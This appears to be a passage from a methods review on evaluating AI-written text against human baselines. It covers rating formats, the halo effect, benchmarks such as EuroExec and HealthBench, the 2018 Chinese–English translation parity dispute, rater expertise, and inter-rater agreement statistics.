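The formats treat missing information and clumsy phrasing differently. The raters marked only words that were in the summary, so they did not penalize the physician for leaving out dates. MQM has an error type for omissions, which translators can mark in the source text. But a summary does not translate ward notes sentence by sentence, so an omission has no single source sentence to mark. On the checklist, the summary loses a mark for each missing date but none for clumsy phrases, because no item covers them.

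The ratings and the votes also disagree because a vote doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one summary. Suppose three of five raters each give the model's summary a mean rating 0.2 higher than the physician's. The other two are alarmed by the wrong dose and rate the physician's summary higher by 1.2 and 1.4. On average, the physician leads by (1.2 + 1.4 − 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.4, but the model wins the vote three to two. A hospital that worries about rare disasters should pay more attention to the ratings and the errors here than to the vote.

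The formats give more similar results over many texts. Song and colleagues had the same professional translators judge translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. All three formats produced largely the same ranking of systems, even though the team had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it was worse at detecting small differences.

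*JudgmentBench* found a much larger difference between formats. The team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. Fifty-one practising lawyers then alternated between scoring documents on Harvey's checklists and choosing the better of two. For each task, the researchers compared the order each format produced with the intended order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The correlation averaged 0.91 for the choices and 0.15 for the checklists. The difference was smaller for individual judgments, where the lawyers favoured the better document 67% of the time when choosing and 54% when scoring. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7.

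Length probably explains much of this. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers brought lawyers back to judge 300 pairs after reversing which document in each pair was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues point out that a thorough legal document may need to be longer, so preferring longer documents isn't necessarily a bias. The checklists also had little chance to separate the documents, since about three quarters of the comparisons on single items were ties. The intended levels differed in qualities such as depth and nuance, which are hard to put into a list.

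### EuroExec, three formats on the same answers

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) used three formats to record judgements of the same texts and included a human baseline. It tested six models on 413 business problems set in Europe. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote the problems, based on cases they had worked on. In one, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose between three ways of expanding into Italy and wants a one-page memo for the supervisory board.

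The experts wrote a checklist of five to ten items for each problem. Two experts from the field then graded every answer without knowing who or what had written it. They rated five attributes from 1 to 5: domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs (localization), reasoning, communication and actionability. They marked each checklist item as met, partly met (counted as half) or missed, and ranked all the answers from best to worst. Grading six answers to one problem took about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours.

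For 33 of the problems, the problem's writer also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it among the models' answers. The human answers got a mean rating of 4.33 and met 94.9% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 4.14 and met 61.9%. This comparison slightly understates the human experts' lead, because the model's figures cover all 413 problems, and the models did worse on the 33 that people also answered.

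| Writer | Mean rating | Checklist met | Ranked first | Average rank of 7 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% | 1.76 | 92.4% |
| Fable 5 | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% | 2.80 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% | 3.68 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3.0% | 4.14 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.50 | 45.3% | 4.5% | 4.50 | 24.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.16 | 37.8% | 1.5% | 5.45 | 12.1% |
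| Mistral Large | 3.05 | 36.9% | 1.5% | 5.67 | 13.6% |

Fable 5 trails the human answers by 0.29 points on the 1-to-5 scale, about 7% of its four-point range. On the checklist it trails by 40 percentage points. The human answers came first in 49 of the 66 rankings.

An answer counts as solving a problem if its mean rating is at least 3 and it meets at least 60% of the checklist. Of the 413 problems, Fable 5 solved 56.9%, GPT-5.5 51.3% and Mistral Large 18.4%. Fable 5's ratings average 4.04, so it must have failed most of its unsolved problems on the checklist. A model's cost roughly predicted how well it did, but an answer's length was almost unrelated to its rating or its checklist score (correlations of 0.09 and 0.11).

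The 40-point gap probably overstates how much better the experts are. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for, while the models were given only the problems. An automatic check rejected problems whose wording gave away the checklist. The grocery memo's checklist requires a breakdown by component of the investment in each of the five years, a comparison of labour costs with and without the Italian expansion, and a countermeasure for each of three to five risks. The problem only specifies a one-page memo that recommends one of the options. Another expert who hadn't seen the checklist would probably have missed some of those items too. Having a second expert answer each problem without the checklist would have shown how many.

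The selection of problems also worked against the models. Writers revised each problem or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met at most 60% of the items. Models tend to miss similar things, so this probably lowered the stronger models' scores as well. No such filter was applied to the human answers. The study's five authors all work for Sovrano AI, which recruited and paid the experts and may benefit from the conclusion that nothing matches human evaluation.

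The rankings are better evidence that the experts were ahead, because knowing the checklist helps less in winning a reader's overall preference. It may still help, since the graders filled in the checklist for the same answers they ranked. The ratings probably understate the difference, because "communication" and "actionability" are broad enough that a fluent memo can score well without the figures the board needs.

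### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a text influences the score on every criterion. For example, a rater who finds a wrong dose in a summary may also mark it down for readability. The five scores are then closer to one overall judgement than to five separate ones, and a gap in readability scores may reflect a difference in correctness.

Arnal and colleagues calculated the correlation between each attribute's score and the average of the other four. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together in fixed proportion.

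| Attribute | Correlation with the other four |
|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.82 |
| Domain knowledge | 0.81 |
| Localization | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.68 |
| Communication | 0.63 |

These figures are high for qualities that should be able to vary separately. If every pair of qualities were equally related, the figures would imply a correlation of roughly 0.63 between any two. In *CLIN* (2026), where people rated 200 short Persian literary texts on six qualities, the strongest correlation between any two qualities was 0.58. In *EuroExec*, communication is the quality least correlated with the others, possibly because a short answer communicates well but loses marks elsewhere.

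Scores on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, because strong models may write answers that are better in every way and some graders are generous on every criterion. To test for a halo effect directly, researchers could change one drug dose in a good summary and see whether its readability score drops. They could also have different raters score different criteria.

The graders' marks for one model's grocery memo suggest how much a general impression can affect ratings. One grader gave it 5 for domain knowledge, actionability and communication, 4 for localization and 2 for reasoning, an average of 4.2. The other gave it 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.8. Yet they nearly agreed on the checklist, counting 2 and 1.5 of its 8 items as met.

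The pattern in that memo holds across the study. Two graders' scores for the same answer correlated at 0.29 for the ratings and 0.52 for the checklist. For any two answers, the order implied by a grader's ratings matched that grader's explicit ranking almost nine times in ten, while two different graders' rankings matched only about two times in three. So when a study's three formats agree, part of the reason may be that each grader is consistent across them.

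The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders still ranked the models in much the same order, except that the harshest graders could not clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. Most graders' ratings averaged between 3.5 and 4.0. Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 problems would have been enough to establish the order of the six models, so the 33 with human answers are too few for fine distinctions.

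Raters' beliefs about the author can also create a halo. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that judgments of literary style followed the label "Human-authored" on most criteria, even when the label was on the wrong text. Judgments of coherence and novelty were less affected by the label. Blinding is therefore important for every format, including checklists whose items leave room for interpretation.

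Arnal and colleagues also compared the experts' scores with automatic ones. Word-overlap scores barely separated the models, with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 tied at 0.43 on a version of ROUGE and three others at 0.41. DeepSeek v4-Pro, used as a judge, agreed with the experts on how to rank the answers more than the experts agreed with each other. But it spread its ratings too widely, giving Fable 5 a 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large a 2.72 where they gave 3.04.

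## Which human text serves as the baseline, and under what conditions

The experts who wrote *EuroExec*'s human answers knew the checklists, which probably added to their 40-point lead. In other studies the human text is weaker than what a professional could produce, because its author wrote it in a hurry or never meant it as an answer to the task. A model can therefore beat one human baseline and lose to another on the same task.

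### Where the human text comes from

The cheapest source of human text is an existing dataset. Many datasets consist of text collected because it was free and resembled the task, such as the bullet points a news site prints beside an article. Researchers can also commission people to do the task, or take documents from working files, as the Groningen team did with physicians' discharge summaries. Recently they have also used text that people wrote with AI help, usually by correcting a model's draft.

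Human texts taken from working files show what the model would replace, including the effects of haste. But the physician who wrote a discharge summary had met the patient and may have included details that are not in the notes. The model could not have included those details, and a rater who checks the summary against the notes may think the physician invented them. Commissioned writers can work from the same material as the model, but their effort depends on the time and money they are offered.

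*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) compared Microsoft's system with three human translations of the same news sentences. Bilingual crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) scored each translation from 0 to 100.

| Text | Mean score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | |
| Commissioned translation from scratch | 68.5 | −0.5 |
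| Commissioned correction of Google Translate's output | 67.3 | −1.7 |
| Translation supplied with the public dataset | 62.1 | −6.9 |

The system ties with people when the baseline is the commissioned translation, but beats them by almost seven points when it is the dataset's translation. Hassan and colleagues had noticed that translators hired through crowdsourcing often use online translation engines and that many barely know one of the two languages, so a dataset's "human" translation may be partly machine-generated.

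### Replacing weak news summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found the same problem in two widely used sets of news summaries. One set uses the bullet points from CNN and Daily Mail articles as summaries. The other, XSUM, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. An opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, which probably explains why raters found only 37% of XSUM's summaries faithful to their articles.

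Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, for $4 per summary. Crowd workers rated a sample of the results. The model was Instruct Davinci, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Text | Share faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset summaries | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
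| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model scored much higher than the dataset summaries on all three criteria. Compared with the freelancers, it scored slightly higher on two and slightly lower on coherence. Six annotators then compared 100 pairs blind and had no overall preference as a group, but each consistently leaned towards either the model or the freelancers. Their agreement on which summary was better was close to chance (0.07, where 1 is perfect).

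The raters were not experts, and the freelancers' experience was in blog posts and product descriptions. The study is good evidence that a weak baseline makes a model look better, but it does not show how Instruct Davinci compared with a news editor.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations. They did not claim that the result held for other languages or kinds of text, or that the system made no mistakes.

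Two groups reanalysed the same translations that summer. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the earlier raters had missed errors because they saw single sentences in random order. They asked professional translators whether the system's translation or the commissioned human one expressed the meaning of the Chinese more accurately.

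| What the translators read | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference is significant only for whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. The system translated every sentence separately, so it could not keep names consistent.

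Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) report in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese test sentences had started out as English news, which translators had put into Chinese. The system was therefore translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and they found that the vocabulary of the originally Chinese half was 13% more varied.

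Five people ranked the translations, and their rankings were converted into scores. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences originally written in English, the system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that was not significant. In a reanalysis of Microsoft's own ratings for the originally Chinese sentences, the human translation was again significantly ahead. Among the five raters, the human lead on originally Chinese sentences was 1.05 points for the two professional translators and 0.38 for the three researchers without translation training.

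Members of both groups then tested the baseline itself in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation from another agency, which had a native English speaker revise it for fluency. When professionals judged whole articles for accuracy, 50% preferred this version and 41% the machine's, a difference that was no longer significant. These figures are close to the earlier 52% and 37%, so the loss of significance means little by itself. The direct comparison of the two human versions is more convincing, since 64% of judgements favoured the original translation for accuracy and 27% the second.

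A bilingual member of the team also counted errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them.

| Sentences with | First human version | Second human version | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |

The second version left out content in more sentences than the machine did, probably because the reviser cut details to make the English read better. A study that used only this version would have found that the machine had fewer omissions than people.

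The 2020 paper recommends hiring professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, rating fluency as well as accuracy, using texts originally written in the source language, and not heavily editing the human translation for fluency. WMT had already adopted original-language texts and document context in 2019. That year, a human translation from English to Czech scored significantly higher than the system that had beaten a human translation in 2018.

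### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 replies were right about that year's system, but machines have since caught up. Kim and colleagues report that in 2023 the human translation from Chinese to English, the language pair in the original dispute, ranked 12th of 16. By 2024 the human translation no longer ranked first in any of their language pairs. These baselines came from translators commissioned by WMT's organizers, so a better translator might still have ranked first.

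For WMT's 2025 comparison, the organizers used professional annotators, harder texts and whole documents of several paragraphs, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

By 2026 human baselines were disappearing from machine translation tests. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for that year's test would be machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026) describes one such set, in which 55% of the translations came from open models, 44% from closed models and 1% from human correction. These references may be excellent, but a score below them shows that a system trails other machines, not how it compares with a person translating from scratch.

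The best translation systems still make mistakes that a bilingual reader would spot. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for women, while a human translator used a word for men.

### Doctors alone and doctors with a model's draft

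HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, uses two kinds of human baseline. Some physicians wrote their answers without AI, and others tried to improve answers from OpenAI's models. A model judge then scored all the answers against the benchmark's physician-written criteria.

The physicians who worked alone scored lower than the models. Those who started from answers by September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from answers by April 2025 models did not.

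Physicians may still have had something to add, since few doctors write long chat answers as part of their job, and a checklist of separate points rewards an answer that covers everything. The scores also depend on the model judge. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) cites HealthBench's own finding that this judge did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. The judge's agreement score was 0.709, where guessing gives 0.50, so many of its verdicts were still wrong or disputable.

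Model drafts edited by a person are a useful baseline for a hospital that plans to have doctors check the model's letters. They are a poor measure of what the doctors could write unaided, because an editor may leave the draft's structure and mistakes in place.

### The average lawyer and the best lawyer

"Human level" can mean the level of an average professional or of the best one, and the two can be far apart. Legalbenchmarks.ai compared lawyers with AI tools at drafting contract clauses. The project used Label Studio's software, and the company's write-up, *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, gives the share of first drafts that were reliable, meaning they followed the instructions, got the facts right and applied the correct law.

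| Writer | Reliable first drafts |
|---|---|
| Lawyers on average | 56.7% |
| Best lawyer | 70.0% |
| General AI tools on average | 58.3% |
| Specialized legal AI tools on average | 57.6% |
| Best AI tool | 73.3% |

The average tool was about as reliable as the average lawyer, and the best tool was slightly more reliable than the best lawyer. But the average tool was about 12 points behind the best lawyer, which is the relevant comparison for a firm that would otherwise give the work to its strongest drafter.

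The best scores are also partly luck. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 drafts, which would mean the best tool beat the best lawyer by one draft. If each of the 14 models the project tested had the same 58% chance on each of 30 drafts, the highest score would average about 73% by luck alone, which is what the best tool scored. A fairer test would pick the best lawyer and the best tool on one set of drafts and compare them on another.

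The write-up omits the tools' names and the test date. Two model judges made most of the decisions, and legal experts decided the cases where the judges disagreed.

### Matching the conditions

If the person and the model work under different conditions, the gap between their ratings includes the effect of those conditions. The person should have the same source material as the model, or the researchers should say what extra information the person had. For XSUM, Zhang and colleagues gave their freelancers the full article, with the opening sentence restored.

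Tools are harder to match. Hassan and colleagues told their translators to work from scratch, without online translation engines. A ban like this keeps the baseline human but makes it less realistic, because many professionals now use AI in their work. Researchers can avoid the choice by collecting one baseline with AI help and one without, as HealthBench did.

Time and pay affect how good the human text is. Zhang and colleagues based their $4 fee on a pilot in which a summary took 12 to 15 minutes. Legal or medical documents can take hours, and text from a rushed expert makes the model look better than it is.

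Text length needs checking even when the model and the human writers receive the same instruction. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so Zhang and colleagues asked it for 25 words to get about 50. Its summaries then averaged 52.0 words, and the freelancers' averaged 53.2. The Groningen researchers did not match lengths, and the model's letters were much shorter than the physicians'.

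A difference in format can look like a difference in judgment. In drafts with high legal risk, specialized legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of outputs, general tools in 55%, and the lawyers in none. Label Studio describes these as risks that the lawyers "missed entirely". Some lawyers may well have missed them, but a lawyer who is asked for a clause may deliver only the clause and put any concerns in a separate email, while a chatbot usually adds comments to its answer. Asking both the lawyers and the tools for a clause and a list of risks would show which explanation is right.

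### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

Many benchmarks leave out tasks that models already do well, because those tasks no longer help to rank models. In a comparison with people, this can make models look worse than people even when the two perform equally well overall.

Suppose a model and a physician each write letters for the same forty patients. Each meets all of the requirements for half of the patients and half of the requirements for the rest, so both average 75%. The physician's weak letters are no more likely to be for the patients the model did badly on than for the others. If the researchers keep only the twenty patients for whom the model scored below 60%, the model's average falls to 50% while the physician's stays at about 75%, which creates a gap of about 25 points between two equally good writers.

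If the same patients were hard for both writers, both averages would fall and no gap would appear. But the overlap is probably partial, so the filter exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount.

Ismail and colleagues used such a filter in a July 2026 study. They had clinicians write difficult cases and kept a case only if GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together averaged below 0.60 on its checklist. The five cases they report had averages from 0.09 to 0.57. Overall, Claude scored 0.47, GPT 0.38 and Gemini 0.37. The filter guaranteed an overall average below 0.60, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary cases.

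With so few cases, a single case can dominate the results. All three models failed 55 of the 108 items that the clinicians considered critical (51%). One obstetric case accounts for 33 of those failures, and without it all three models failed 22 of 70 (31%).

The study has no human baseline. The checklists come from an ideal answer that a clinician drafted for each case, so using that answer as the baseline would create the same problem as in *EuroExec*.

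HealthBench shows how much selection matters. The strongest model scored 0.60 on the whole set and 0.32 on the hard subset of 1,000 conversations.

The translation benchmark with the Czech nurses also consists of items that leading models struggle with. It contains 3,456 items in 109 languages, and contributors supplied a correct translation for each. Zouhar and colleagues, who collected the items, state that they do not measure the quality a typical user gets. Such a collection helps researchers find weaknesses and track whether new models fix them. To compare models with people, researchers should choose the tasks before any model attempts them, or also report results for the full set from which they selected the failures.

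### No significant difference and equivalence

Under Microsoft's definition, a machine reaches parity when a test finds no significant difference. Small studies rarely find significant differences, so a researcher could claim parity by collecting too little data. For example, if raters prefer the physician's letter in seven of ten pairs, the result is not significant (P = .34), and the model has reached parity by this definition.

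Läubli and colleagues noted in 2018 that readers may take "parity" as evidence of equivalence. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the model and the human writer are equally good. Researchers first decide what difference is too small to matter. For example, they might call the two equivalent if each wins between 45% and 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. They then calculate the 90% confidence interval for the model's win rate and conclude that the two are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within those limits.

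The translators' judgements of single sentences in 2018 show the difference. Excluding ties, the machine won 103 of 189 comparisons (54.5%), which is not significantly different from 50%. The 90% interval runs from about 48.5% to 60.5%, so the result also fails the equivalence test. There are too few comparisons to show either a difference or equivalence. If the two translations were equally good, researchers would need about 860 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of showing it within these limits.

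Hassan and colleagues' claim failed because of the raters, the isolated sentences and the translated sources. They had at least 1,827 ratings for each text, so too little data does not explain their tie. More ratings of the same kind would have made the result more precise without fixing these problems.

### What a study should report about its baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Its items on human baselines apply equally well to written work.

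| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who the people were | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| How well they did | Summary statistics | The uncertainty, and the reason for choosing those statistics |
| How they worked | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated them and how long they actually took |
| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Support for that reason, and the limits of the comparison |

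Researchers must also disclose important differences between the human test and the model's test, such as whether people answered only questions in their own specialty. McCaslin and colleagues want this information in the report itself, even when another organization collected the baseline or described it elsewhere. Label Studio's account of the legal comparison would fail the first and third items because it omits how many lawyers wrote drafts, how long they had and what tools they could use.

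The standard assumes that people take a test, so it has no item on text written before the study. A study of written work should also state where the human text came from, whether its writer had seen the rubric, whether AI helped write it, and whether any model's results influenced the choice of tasks.

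## Who the experts are and how far they agree

Even strong human writing will score higher than model text only if the raters can tell that it is better. In several studies, experts and people without training in the field judged the same texts, and the two groups often disagreed about whether the human text was better.

### Translators and crowd workers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google collected new scores for translations from WMT's 2020 comparison. WMT's crowd workers had ranked a professional's Chinese-to-English translation behind all eight machine systems.

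The Google team had both crowd workers and professional translators score each sentence from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), with the rest of the document in view. For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten, while the crowd workers ranked them second and seventh. The two groups also used the scale differently when scoring English to German.

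| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers gave nearly everything about a 5, so the best human translation led the best machine translation by only 0.20 points. The professionals put that gap at 1.21. They also ranked the paraphrase, a translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could, above all the machine systems. Crowd workers ranked it below two of them, probably because a free translation looks wrong to someone who checks it word by word.

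### Teachers and crowd workers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, ran a similar test on fiction. They took 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum, with the stories members had written for them, and had GPT-2, a 2019 model, write stories for the same prompts. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and three English teachers rated the same story fragments, each up to 150 words long, from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

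| Criterion | Gap, crowd, one story at a time | Gap, crowd, both stories together | Gap, teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | +0.21 | +0.44 | +0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +0.19 | +0.79 | +1.28 |
| Likability | +0.09 | +0.49 | +0.73 |

Crowd workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished human stories from GPT-2's. The first column averages the ratings from three runs of the human stories, each on a different day. GPT-2 would have scored higher than the human writers on grammar if only the second day's run had been used.

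When crowd workers saw the human and GPT-2 stories together, the gap between their relevance ratings for the two quadrupled, so their earlier ratings had suffered partly from having nothing to compare with. The teachers found a larger gap without seeing the stories together, but they had rated all the human stories a week before the GPT-2 stories, so they had a standard in mind.

Some of the crowd workers also barely read the stories. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a story. One worker spent a median of 13 seconds per story, but Amazon recorded an average of six minutes because the worker had opened many tasks at once. Using crowd workers also saved little money, since rating 200 stories cost $144 with them and $187.50 with the teachers.

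Because of these results, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) used three other English teachers instead of crowd workers to rate a similar set of 400 stories. These teachers also rated the human stories higher, by 0.20 points on grammar, 1.10 on how well the sentences fit together, 0.97 on relevance and 1.19 on likability. But they gave the human stories 3.76 for grammar, while the earlier teachers gave 4.50 to stories from the same forum. A new panel therefore has to rate the human baseline again, because its scores aren't comparable with an earlier panel's.

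### Facts and literary taste

Untrained raters are also poor at noticing false statements. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, some with planted errors. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 pairs.

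The experts rated correct answers of about 100 words 270 points above equally long answers with several major errors on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 83% of comparisons. The crowd workers rated them only 66 points higher, or about 59% of comparisons, and rated the long answers with major errors above correct answers of 50 words. The experts were well-educated readers but not specialists in the topics, so the comparison is better evidence about careful reading than about specialist knowledge. The exact ratings are uncertain because they come from 200 pairs spread over twelve kinds of answer.

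The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) also cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content, and that they are especially bad at judging usefulness and repetition. Crowd ratings may be adequate for fluency, but they are a poor substitute for an expert panel on most of what a hospital wants to know about a discharge letter.

In recent comparisons, expert and lay readers disagree about what makes a story good. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 raters, including critics, students and lay readers. The raters fell roughly into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, favoured readable stories with rich language, and the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its theme. Marco and colleagues think this difference explains much of why some studies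 find that AI writes better fiction than people while others find the opposite.

In another 2025 study, researchers asked writers from master's programmes in creative writing and AI models to imitate well-known authors. When the models worked from a prompt alone, expert readers clearly preferred the human passages, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model on an author's own books, both groups tended to prefer the model's passages. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns author's voice, even experts prefer it*, one of the researchers says he is fairly confident that the style result would hold for longer texts, but sees coherence over a whole book as the bigger challenge.

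### Choosing and preparing the raters

Raters should be experts in what each criterion measures. In the invented case of the hip patient, a surgeon should judge whether the date for stopping the blood thinner is correct, while a family doctor is better placed to judge whether the letter is usable. An English teacher can judge whether the letter is clear but would probably miss the doubled dose. Researchers can assign each criterion to the people best able to judge it, as long as the same people judge both the model's texts and the human baseline.

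Raters also need practice before they can use a scale consistently. All three teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale. They had to adjust again when they began rating the weaker GPT-2 stories, and they suggested showing human and GPT-2 stories side by side and writing a proper rubric. Most crowd workers rated only one or two stories, too few to get this practice.

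Raters practice in a calibration round. Each rater scores the same ten or so texts alone, and then the panel discusses the scores that differ most. The researchers clarify any instructions that raters misunderstood and check agreement again on new texts. The practice texts should include both human and model writing, and their scores should be left out of the results, as in a pilot of the criteria.

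Discussion can also settle disagreements after the main rating. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had differed most. They first rescored these without seeing their old marks, and one of them contradicted their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases. After discussion they reached consensus on 80% of the stories. Researchers should still publish the marks from before any discussion, because the more confident rater may have persuaded the other.

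Some researchers look for good raters instead of training them. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) screens crowd workers to find those who agree closely with one another when rating summaries. This removes people who click at random, but workers who agree may all miss the same problems.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two physicians each check 50 letters for a factual error. Both find an error in the same 5 letters and no error in 35 others. Each also finds an error in 5 letters where the other finds none. They agree on 40 of the 50 letters, or 80%.

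Two physicians will agree on some letters by chance. Each physician says yes to 10 of the 50 letters, or 20%. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the letters and no to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement exceeds this 68%, as a fraction of the 32 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement.

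Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa between Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts was 0.08.

Because kappa is low, the share of letters counted as containing an error depends on the rule the researchers use. It is 10% if both physicians must report the error and 30% if one report is enough. A third physician could settle the ten disputed letters.

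Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of raters, even if some raters skipped some texts. It compares disagreements instead of agreements.

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the two physicians, alpha is 0.38, slightly higher than kappa because alpha corrects for small samples. On a rating scale, alpha can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

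Both measures depend on how much the texts differ. If the physicians had both said yes on 20 letters, both said no on 20, and split on 10, they would again have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.6. The teachers' marks for GPT-2's stories show the same effect. All three teachers gave the same grammar mark to 24.5% of the stories and the same relevance mark to 25.5%, yet alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. The grammar marks were mostly 4s and 5s, so the teachers would often have matched by chance, while the relevance marks ranged widely. An alpha of 0.00 doesn't prove that the teachers cannot judge grammar, so a study should report raw agreement alongside it.

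### Why raters disagree

Low agreement sometimes means that the criterion is vague. One of the teachers marked slang down as bad grammar, and another accepted it because it suited the story. Neither was wrong, since the question asked only how grammatically correct the text was. One sentence in the instructions on how to treat slang would probably have removed that disagreement.

The teachers also disagreed when one of them lacked the background knowledge to understand a story, and better instructions don't help with that. If the disagreements cluster on certain topics, the researchers should find raters who know those topics instead of averaging correct marks with mistaken ones.

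Raters can also disagree because they have different tastes. Alpha for likability was close to zero or below it in both groups of teachers, at −0.01 and 0.08 for the human stories and −0.07 and −0.21 for GPT-2's. Asking people to rate the same texts again some weeks later helps to distinguish taste from guessing or carelessness, because raters with different tastes will keep their own opinions even when they differ from the rest of the panel. Zhang and colleagues' six annotators of news summaries disagreed with one another in this consistent way.

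If raters disagree because their tastes differ, pushing them towards consensus destroys information. A 50% win rate could come from readers who can't tell the texts apart, or from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences. A publisher would want to know which, and researchers can show it by reporting each rater's win rate separately.

### How many raters and how many texts

Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers that used crowd workers to judge creative and other open-ended text. Fourteen didn't report how many raters or how many texts they used. Among the rest, three raters per text and 100 texts were most common.

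Whether three raters are enough depends on how far they agree. In *EuroExec*, two graders' ratings of the same answer correlated at only 0.29. The standard Spearman-Brown formula predicts how strongly a panel's average rating would correlate with that of another panel of the same size.

Reliability of the average = (number of raters × correlation) ÷ (1 + (number of raters − 1) × correlation)

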